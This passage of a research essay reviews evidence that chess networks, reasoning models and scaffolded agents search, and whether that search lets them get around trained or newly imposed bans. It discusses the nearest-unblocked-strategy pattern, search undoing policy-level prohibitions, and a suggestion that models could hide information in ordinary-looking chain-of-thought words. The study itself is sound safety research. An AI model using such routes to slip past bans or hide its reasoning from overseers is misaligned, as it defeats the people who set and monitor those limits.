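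Newer networks have reduced the need for search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report a rating of 2374 for the policy of a newer Leela network, and 2466 when the program compares the values of the positions after each legal move. They set their scale using the 270-million-parameter transformer's earlier rating, so their results can be roughly compared with the earlier ones. Looking one move ahead with the new network is about as good as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. The network also made the full Leela program, with search, over 100 points stronger, so a better policy also helps search.

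The latest attempt to improve the policy alone brought only a small gain. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained the new network further on games it played against itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, but they warn that picking the best of many versions probably inflates the figure.

They also measured how often the network finds a forced checkmate, before this extra training:

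| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong, and their first moves are probably also harder for it to find. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, so dividing the success rate for mates in five (58.0%) by the rate for mates in four (77.2%) gives a rough success rate of 75% for the first move. The same calculation gives 99% for a mate in two. A search program can take longer on the harder mate, but a single forward pass does a fixed amount of computation.

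### Evidence that the network looks ahead

Leela's policy learns to predict which moves a tree search will visit most. It could do this with heuristics alone, or by working out some of the consequences of a move itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for the second kind of computation in a 15-layer transformer from the Leela project. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to see where it stores information about a move.

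They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land on the third move.

The first test was activation patching. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the network's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the changed position into the original. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle averaged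 0.55 when that square, the first move's destination and the changed square were excluded.

The second test removed connections between squares. A transformer moves information between squares through *attention heads*, each of which has a weight for every pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, a single weight often carries information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

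Jenner and colleagues also found attention heads whose connections follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's destination square, which should hide what the piece could do next. The log odds of the network's top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test.

In the third test, a simple probe was given the first move's destination and decoded where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so most of that accuracy must come from what the trained network had learned.

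Together these tests are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult tactical positions. They don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead. How much it does so varies greatly with the position.

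### Reading a move from each layer

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles the network got right. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies the same network on puzzles it got wrong.

The logit lens shows what move a network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. To read layer 8, for example, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the part of the network that outputs move probabilities. They then had each layer's policy play in a tournament. The ratings were 993 at layer 5, 1082 at layer 10, 1670 at the second-to-last layer and 2268 at the final output.

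The preferences often change from layer to layer instead of gradually settling on one move. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured a check, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. The correct knight sacrifice ranked first only at the end.

Sometimes an earlier layer favors the winning move but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases *forgotten puzzles*. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves were on the board, so the network could finish the winning line even though it did not start it.

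These numbers come from puzzles chosen for their difficulty. The network solved 88.6% of the 10,000 puzzles in the ordinary set, and the paper's other figures imply that it forgot roughly 450 of them.

### Look-ahead still works in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests in these positions and found much the same pattern as in solved puzzles. This is evidence against the explanation that look-ahead fails here and an earlier layer finds the move by luck or by a heuristic. Patching the third move's destination had an unusually large effect. Removing the single attention weight lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

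However, the network may have found some of the forgotten solutions without look-ahead. Among puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, removing the attention weight displaced that move in 29.9%. In the others, the network may have used different connections, or a heuristic may have been enough.

The value output provides separate evidence that the network can recognize the better move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network chose. But the network doesn't make this comparison when it picks a move, because each estimate requires another forward pass on the position after that move. A program that compared those two moves would correct nearly all of these errors, which helps explain why Leela solves more puzzles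 with its value output than with its policy.

### Learned caution as the cause

In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten moves, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers have learned to favor safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these.

To measure such preferences, they used scores from an old version of Stockfish for features such as the safety of one's own king. If move $m$ changes the score by $\Delta c_m$, and the policy at layer $\ell$ gives that move probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, the layer's preference is the average change

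$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 20 and a sacrifice lowers it by 50. If a layer gives the quiet move 70% and the sacrifice 30%, its preference for king safety is $14 - 15 = -1$. If the next layer gives them 90% and 10%, the preference rises to $18 - 5 = 13$. In the real network, early and middle layers favoured attacking features, while later layers put increasing weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

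The researchers then tested whether this caution causes the forgetting by steering the network against it. For each preference, they calculated a direction in the activations that raises or lowers it, using positions from ordinary games instead of puzzles. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at the second-to-last layer. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the ordinary set, it solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering along random directions helped much less.

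This is good evidence that caution contributes to the forgetting, but steering does more than recover forgotten answers. With the same setting, the network also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved. Steering makes the network more aggressive in general, and aggressive play tends to work in puzzles. The researchers don't explain exactly how the late layers produce the caution, and they steered only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several.

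Training a network to solve more puzzles can make it a worse player. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the newer Leela network on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. One plausible reason is that the network lost some caution that helps in ordinary games, though such narrow training could also have damaged other skills.

### What explicit search does with a forgotten move

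Leela's policy learns from the results of search, so a fault in that search might explain the forgotten puzzles. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran each puzzle through the search that produces the training data. The search visited the correct move most often in 99.4% of cases and gave it an average of 93.1% of its visits. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move. It apparently learned to prefer safer moves in other positions and applied that preference to these.

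The same experiment shows that Leela can still solve the forgotten puzzles with the final layer's cautious policy when it plays normally, using search. It needed more search with that policy than with the second-to-last layer's. On puzzles the network already solved, the final layer helped.

AlphaZero's formula for choosing which move to search shows why it takes more simulations to try a sacrifice when the policy gives it a lower probability. Suppose there are two moves, a quiet one worth 0.2 and a winning sacrifice. An untried move is assigned a value of 0, the exploration constant is $c = 1.5$, and the first simulation goes to the quiet move.

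| Probability the policy gives the sacrifice | Simulations of the quiet move before the search tries the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3 |
| 6% | 27 |
| 0.1% | almost 20,000 |

Once the search has tried the sacrifice and found that it wins, the sacrifice quickly gets most of the visits. A search limited to 400 simulations would find the sacrifice in the first two cases and miss it in the third.

### How far this applies to trained-in prohibitions

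A developer who trains a policy to avoid some action might worry that the policy will work out how useful the action is. The forgotten puzzles show that a learned preference can determine the network's move even when the network represents the consequences of a better one. This is the opposite of Soares's story about deception, in which general problem-solving gets around a trained aversion. Finding look-ahead inside a network is therefore not enough to predict that the network will act on it.

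Leela's caution about sacrifices is a weak model for a prohibition, though, because a prohibition that failed as often would be useless. Nobody trained the network never to sacrifice, and about a quarter of the ordinary puzzles it solves involve a sacrifice. Among the difficult puzzles, it solved nearly three times as many as it forgot.

Miłosz and colleagues found that when the newer network fails a puzzle, the winning move is its second choice 71% of the time. In those cases, banning its first choice would make the network play the winning move without any search. A program that sampled moves from the policy's probabilities would also play it some of the time.

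Adding search could undo a prohibition that exists only in the policy's preferences. Leela's search scores positions by the chance of winning, with no penalty for risk, so the policy's caution only delays the search in choosing a risky move. If developers trained an aversion into a policy and then used it to guide a search that scored only task success, the aversion might hold in quick tests but fail when the search had more time. The ban has to apply to the search as well, as with the parcel robot's blocked corridor.

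None of these experiments imposed a new ban on the network, but Ruoss and colleagues faced a similar problem. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times. Their transformer receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would cause a third repetition. They added a check outside the network that resets the score of any such move to 50%, the value of a draw. A program that is winning then switches to its next-best move. But the check covers only the next move, so the program still can't plan ahead to prevent an opponent from forcing a repetition.

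## Whether a reasoning model's chain of thought is search

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per forward pass, and each pass reads all the text so far. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In the chain of thought, the model can propose a step, check it and go back. If this amounts to search, a reasoning model might find a way around a new ban even when a single forward pass could not.

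### What a single forward pass can do

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) derive some consequences of this limit. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer that answers immediately can tell, for graphs of every size, whether two points are connected. Checking whether a robot can still reach G after a street closes is a problem of this kind.

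The result is about graphs of unlimited size. A network with enough layers can handle a small graph, just as Leela's policy can look several moves ahead in chess. A forward pass may therefore contain some search, but the number of layers limits how deep that search can go.

Language models do some planning within a forward pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit", and the second line ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the line ended with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

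This is clear evidence of look-ahead, since the model chose its earlier words to suit an ending it had already picked. It is weaker evidence of search, because the model might either compare the lines that each ending would produce or just have a ranked list of rhymes and move to the second when the first is unavailable.

### What writing adds

Written tokens give the model a memory and let it carry out more sequential steps, because each pass can build on results that earlier passes wrote down. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the input's length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

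In the closed-street example, a robot with ten junctions between the fork and the closure had to recompute ten values in the right order. A language model could write each value on its own line and use it to calculate the next. The length of the calculation would then depend on how much the model writes, not on how many layers it has.

In Conjecture's version of his post, Millidge suggested that a model could also hide information for later passes in its choice of ordinary-looking words. He thought ordinary language-model training would probably have difficulty producing this. But a chain of thought is a scratchpad, and he also pointed out that scratchpads exist to carry information from one pass to the next.

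### A short trace on a number puzzle

In the game Countdown, a player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, give the example of making 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, using each number once. A model's chain of thought might go like this (the trace is invented):

| Step | What the model writes | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try 44 − 36 = 8 | 74, 24, 8 |
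| 2 | Try 74 − 24 = 50 | 50, 8 |
| 3 | 50 + 8 = 58, 50 − 8 = 42, 50 × 8 = 400. None works, so go back to step 1 | 74, 24, 8 |
| 4 | Try 24 − 8 = 16 | 74, 16 |
| 5 | 74 + 16 = 90, 74 − 16 = 58. This isn't getting close, so start again | 74, 24, 36, 44 |
| 6 | Try 74 − 44 = 30 | 24, 36, 30 |
| 7 | Try 36 − 24 = 12 | 30, 12 |
| 8 | 30 − 12 = 18, which is the target | 18 |

Training determines what the model tries. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows four operations, so there are roughly 24 possible first steps, 12 second steps and 4 third steps, or 1,152 sequences. The model tries only a few of them. It mostly subtracts, presumably because it has learned that subtraction helps when the target is smaller than all the numbers.

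The decision to give up is also learned. At step 5 the model abandons 44 − 36 after trying two of about twelve ways to continue. This happens to be right, since no continuation reaches 18, but the model has not checked the other ten or so.

The model chooses between branches using sums it computes at run time. It rejects two branches after the sums in steps 3 and 5, and confirms another with the sum in step 8. The puzzle need not have appeared in training. If someone banned subtracting 44 from 74, the model could reject that step and continue until it found another solution, such as (74 + 24) − (36 + 44) = 18. However, the network also relies on learned responses to do the arithmetic, so a wrong sum can lead it to reject a good branch or keep a bad one.

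### Training a network on searches that include mistakes

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn this procedure from examples. They ran 12 handwritten search strategies on Countdown puzzles and wrote out the states each search visited, including dead ends. This produced 500,000 texts, of which 57% reached a solution. They trained a transformer with 250 million parameters from scratch on these texts, and another on clean solutions to all 500,000 puzzles.

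On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of puzzles, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions. It did better even though it had seen far fewer correct solutions. Much of the advantage probably comes from making more attempts at each puzzle, since a trace counted as correct if a valid solution appeared anywhere in it. A model that has learned only clean solutions usually can't recover from a bad first step.

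The handwritten programs could calculate the result of each operation using the rules of arithmetic, but the model had to predict it and made about two arithmetic errors per trace. Its searches didn't closely follow any one of the 12 strategies. Further training that rewarded correct solutions raised its success rate by 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the handwritten strategies could solve, so they had learned something more flexible than copying their examples.

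Full searches quickly become too long to write out. A trace for five numbers can take 60,000 tokens, but this model could read only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that Stream of Search used heuristics to keep its traces short, which lowered performance. A model trained on these shortened traces learns to leave out part of the search.

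### Reinforcement learning from correct answers

Reasoning models can learn to backtrack without examples of search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a pretrained language model with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. During training, its first-attempt accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its chains of thought also became much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches.

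These habits probably existed before reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two small language models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen improved far more, and even before this training it had checked its work and backtracked more often than Llama. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning, it matched or exceeded Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

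The result fits Turner's account of reward, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen backtracking if the model already backtracks sometimes. After training, backtracking is a learned response, but it lets the model compare options it has not seen before.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems that it could not solve before, or it might only make it find the same solutions more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training using a measure called pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

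$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the rate to 60% for one and lowers it to zero for the other.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 92% |
| After training | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is much better than the original on its first attempt but can solve fewer problems in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, where the original models overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

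Lucky guesses could produce this result in mathematics, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. In one set of 25 such problems, the original model had given at least one sound chain of thought for 24. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is much harder because a program has to pass a series of tests. The original models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, as expected if training mostly selected from solutions the original models could already produce.

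The advantage formula for the parcel robot helps explain why. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal the average, so the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts turns up in about 0.8% of groups of 8 attempts, the size used in part of the study, and in about 3% of groups of 32. Yue and colleagues tried groups of 32 and found a slight improvement, but the original model still did better when each model was allowed many attempts.

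By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts. At least in these experiments, models could therefore learn new ways of reasoning more easily from examples than from rewards.

The conclusion may not hold for larger training runs. Yue and colleagues mostly studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might let reinforcement learning go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities with a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier to harder problems. The earlier experiment on written regulations is also some evidence against a strict limit,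 since training found more of the known loopholes than sampling many plans from the untrained model did.

For bans, pass@128 can be misleading in either direction. The original model's rare solutions are useful only if something can distinguish them from its failures, and a person who imposes a new ban seldom provides an automatic test. The trained model is therefore likely to get around most bans better in practice. But if training has made unusual plans rarer, it may do worse on a ban that only an unusual plan can get around.

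### How reasoning models search badly

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models wander instead of exploring systematically. They call an exploration systematic if every step is legal, it reaches a goal, and it contains no unnecessary steps. The models they tested broke these conditions by skipping parts of the problem, going back to the wrong point, or using outdated information. In one trace, a model trying to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8 kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which it had already calculated as 19. In another, a model repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

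Lu and colleagues show how occasional omissions add up in long searches. A solution lies at the end of $d$ two-way decisions, and at each one the model keeps the branch it needs with probability $q$. If there are $m$ solutions, their formula for the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With $q = 0.9$, the chances are as follows.

| Decisions ($d$) | One solution | Ten solutions |
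|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 40 | 2% | 15% |

The difference between the columns matters for bans because a ban removes solutions. A model could almost always solve a problem with ten decisions and ten solutions, then succeed only 39% of the time after a ban removes nine of them. However, the formula treats the solutions as independent. A model that skips a branch misses every solution on it, so the true success rate with ten solutions would often be lower than the one in the table.

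In a test of omissions, six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to list every distinct ordering of a set with repeated elements. As the number of orderings grew, all six listed a smaller share of them, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. This task is more demanding than getting around a ban, which takes only one good alternative. The models also had to write their reasoning in a fixed format, which may have made the task harder. The results show that the models' search is incomplete, but it could still be useful.

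Better search would not fix some failures of reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that these models failed at about the same point in puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi whether or not the prompt included the solution procedure. A model that only has to follow a procedure doesn't need to search, so these failures must come from errors in carrying out the steps.

Reasoning models also fail on familiar puzzles, in a way that is closer to the problem of bans. According to *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), o3 and Qwen3-32B sometimes applied the usual solution to a slightly changed version of a well-known puzzle, even though the prompt stated the change. A long chain of thought doesn't help much if every step follows the original puzzle's rules.

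### Planning with disguised names

Planning benchmarks can separate general planning from familiarity with a subject by replacing every meaningful name with a random string. "Drive truck to Paris" might become "xqz k7 p2". The change doesn't affect a classical planner, which searches using only the formal rules, but a language model that relied on what it knew about trucks would do worse.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new tasks in eight settings, including Sokoban and a block-stacking problem called Blocksworld. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked each plan. The table includes results from a later revision of the paper.

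| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner with 30 minutes per task | 234 | 234 | 0% |

These results are strong evidence that some language models can plan. The strongest reasoning model nearly matched a competition-winning planner, even with disguised names, while GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved very little.

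In its chains of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out from structure which standard problem lay behind the random strings in four of the eight settings, including Sokoban, so it could have used what it had learned about those problems. But this doesn't seem to explain its success, because its total fell by about the same proportion in the four settings it recognized (from 104 to 97) as in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134).

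A model may solve a planning problem without searching. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks. This works for any arrangement and requires no comparison of alternatives, so it is better described as a learned procedure than as search. It would fail if a new rule limited how many blocks could be on the table.

In a smaller experiment, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the terms in Blocksworld so that they lost their meaning, leaving the rules and the shortest plans unchanged. The share of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow in the current position. Its knowledge of what each action requires seems to have become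 less reliable.

### Planning with added rules

Unlike disguised names, a ban shrinks the set of permitted plans. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such restrictions more directly in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. They wrote 100 short constraints for Blocksworld and 100 for a game of finding a coin in a house, and paired each with a suitable problem. Some constraints change the starting position or the goal. Others restrict the plan itself, for example by requiring the planner to move the yellow block immediately after each move of the red block.

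Adding a single sentence often halved the success rate. Even Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model in the study, did about 30% worse. Huang and colleagues describe errors that include plans that ignore the new rule and plans that break the original ones. A model that ignored the new rule would still pass whenever its usual plan happened to obey it, so not every remaining success shows that a model adapted its plan to the rule.

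The halving doesn't directly measure rerouting either. Constraints on the starting position or the goal change the problem instead of ruling out a route, and a few of the constrained problems have no solution. For example, the blue block can't go on the red one if no stack may ever be more than one block high.

*MindTopo* (2026) lists related errors in spatial puzzles that models play move by move, such as treating a cell as free after it has been blocked, or planning from the starting position instead of the current one. The closed-street robot also acted on outdated information, because its stored values described a town in which B–G was still open. A language model has the correct information in its text but may fail to use it when choosing the next step.

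### Learned proposals and learned checks

A chain of thought like the one in the number puzzle is search in the sense used here. But the model's proposals and evaluations both come from a trained network, so they are amortized. This makes the search less powerful than a chess program's, which has exact rules for legal moves and checkmate.

A simple calculation shows how much the checks matter. Suppose each plan the model proposes is good with probability $p$. The model accepts a good plan with probability $a$ and mistakenly accepts a bad one with probability $b$. If it keeps proposing independent plans until it accepts one, the plan it ends up with is good with probability

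$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

The table uses $a = 0.9$.

| Proposals that are good ($p$) | Bad plans that pass the check ($b$) | Final plan is good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% |

A model that sometimes proposes a good plan will always find one if it thinks long enough and its checks are perfect. With imperfect checks, more thinking can't raise the success rate above the figure in the last column. This limit distinguishes a reasoning model from the direct optimizer that Millidge described, which finds the best solution when it has unlimited computation.

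A novel prohibition lowers $p$ because the plans the model usually proposes no longer count as good, and it may raise $b$ because the model hasn't been trained to recognize violations. The calculation also treats proposals as independent, which they aren't in real chains of thought. Later proposals will be better if the model takes its rejected steps into account, and otherwise they will repeat earlier ones.

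The text also may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. Lu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations in a number puzzle but recalled only a few when asked to summarize its attempts. A model could also pick its answer within the first few passes and then write a search that leads to it. The rhyming couplets show that a model can choose an ending before it writes the words that lead there.

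### Measuring success at new bans against thinking time

The most informative experiment would vary how much a model can write and measure how often it gets around a new ban. The available evidence is indirect. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more tokens when the names were disguised, but their experiment didn't control how much it wrote, and harder tasks take more tokens.

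Researchers could start with disguised planning tasks that a model already solves. To each task, they would add a rule, unlike those in common benchmarks, that forbids an action the model's usual plan depends on. They would use a classical planner to confirm that another plan exists, then limit the chain of thought to, say, 0, 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 tokens. For comparison, they would divide the same number of tokens among several separate attempts and have the model choose the best.

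| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High success even with no chain of thought | A learned workaround, or search within a forward pass |
| Success rises with the limit, and one long chain does better than separate attempts | Search in which rejected steps improve later ones |
| Success rises equally in both conditions | Repeated sampling from the learned policy, followed by a check |
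| Low success at every limit, although the model can tell which plans break the ban | Its proposals rarely include a permitted plan that works |
| Low success at every limit, and the model can't tell which plans break the ban | Its learned checks don't cover the ban |

The researchers could also edit the chain of thought, as others edited the routes inside the Sokoban network. After the model proposes a permitted plan, they could insert a false statement that the plan violates the ban. If the model then tries a different plan, its written checks influence its choice. If it gives the same plan, it probably chose that plan before writing the check.

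## How tools, scaffolds and long tasks add search from outside the network

A language model can become part of a system that searches even if its weights and way of reasoning don't change. Developers often run models inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The combination is usually called an *agent*. The scaffold can have the model propose many candidates and keep the best, pass back the environment's response to each action, or keep the model working for hundreds of attempts. Any of these may let an agent get around a ban that would have stopped the network alone.

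### Programs that generate and score candidates

In a chain of thought, a model can return to an option it abandoned, but only if it generates a step that goes back to it. A tree-search program keeps the list of untried options outside the model. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) divides this kind of search into three parts: a language model proposes actions, a transition function gives the state each action leads to, and a model scores that state after writing a reason for the score.

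*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) applies the method to agents that carry out tasks on websites. The program repeats a loop:

1. It goes to the highest-scoring page it has not yet explored.
2. A language model proposes several actions there.
3. The program tries them and records the pages they lead to.
4. A model that can read images scores each new page, using the task description and screenshots.

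The search ends when a page scores above a set threshold or the budget runs out. Larger search trees gave better results.

For example, an office agent might have to reorder printer toner. The scores are 0.7 for the usual supplier's page, 0.5 for an online marketplace and 0.2 for the printer's manual. The program tries the supplier first, but the account is suspended and every page beyond that point scores 0.1. The marketplace now has the highest score of any unexplored page, so the program goes there and finds the toner. The model doesn't need to remember the marketplace or decide to go back.

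If the office bans marketplace purchases, the programmers can delete marketplace pages from the search tree. If they only mention the ban in the task description, its effect depends on how much the scoring model lowers those pages' scores.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for computer programs instead of actions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it maintains a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model receives some of the better programs and writes altered versions. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the new versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system compiles each new program and returns only correct, high-ranking ones to its database. It also preserves some variety, for instance in program length and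 complexity, so that the population doesn't become many copies of one idea.

Imperfect checks limit a chain of thought, but AlphaEvolve's loop avoids this limit because an exact evaluator never accepts a bad program. AlphaEvolve is therefore fairly close to Millidge's direct optimizer, although it can only find programs that the language model can propose.

If a user adds a rule to the evaluator that limits each program's memory use, the loop discards the programs that break it and continues from the best of the others. This is the nearest-unblocked-strategy pattern, and it occurs whether or not the network compares options internally.

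### Errors and refusals in place of a transition model

Many scaffolds show the model the result of its last action and prompt it for the next one, without a separate program to score candidates. The agent doesn't have to predict which actions a ban blocks, because it can try one and read the error message. If the action is blocked, the agent has to do something different.

The right response to a failed tool call depends on the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) argues that an agent should repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct the input if it was faulty, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. The study tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a temporary fault, five of six models in the middle of this range repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, including one that never did.

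Woo and colleagues also found that the same error text could lead to different actions depending on its place in the conversation. When they removed the failed call and left only a note about it, Llama models became much worse at stopping when they should. Keeping the call and putting the note in a new user message avoided this. A planner that used the error only to correct its transition model would act the same wherever the message appeared, so these models seem to rely partly on learned responses to the form of a conversation.

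Very small models can become more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. To find out why, Gumaan compared the error message $o^{\times}$ with a neutral acknowledgement $o^{\varnothing}$ that did not mention success or failure. If $C$ is the earlier text and $a$ the failed call, the change in the log probability of writing $a$ again is

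$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,o^{\times})}{\pi(a\mid C)}=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,o^{\varnothing})}{\pi(a\mid C)}+\log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,o^{\times})}{\pi(a\mid C,a,o^{\varnothing})}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the call appearing in the text, and the second is the effect of marking it as a failure. The first term accounted for 83% of the increase. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. The copying effect weakened in larger models, so the result may not apply to the strongest agents.

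*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a novel prohibition. The researchers made functions unavailable partway through planning tasks but ensured that each task still had a solution. The agents could often identify the right function in ordinary conditions, but they struggled to form backup plans after a failure, even when the researchers narrowed the set of alternatives. The study used 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

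Agents can also misjudge which of their actions caused a failure. In a case from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent in a simulated house picked up a hand towel and then failed to clean it in a sink. The scaffold let the agent return to an earlier point and keep its notes. In those notes, the agent blamed the cleaning step, so it twice went back to a point when it was already holding the towel. When it finally went back to a point before it had picked up the towel, it immediately picked it up again. Similarly, the robot in the six-street town met the barrier at B but needed to change its choice at A.

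Results from a navigation game suggest that recovery from loops becomes much rarer as tasks get harder. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro looped on 13% of easy tasks but recovered in 62% of those cases. On hard tasks, the best recovery rate of any model was 12%, and most were close to zero. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) suggests that an agent working on a mechanical puzzle may have kept repeating moves partly because failed actions left its observations unchanged. The agent looped less when its observations were noisier, perhaps because its input then varied slightly each time.

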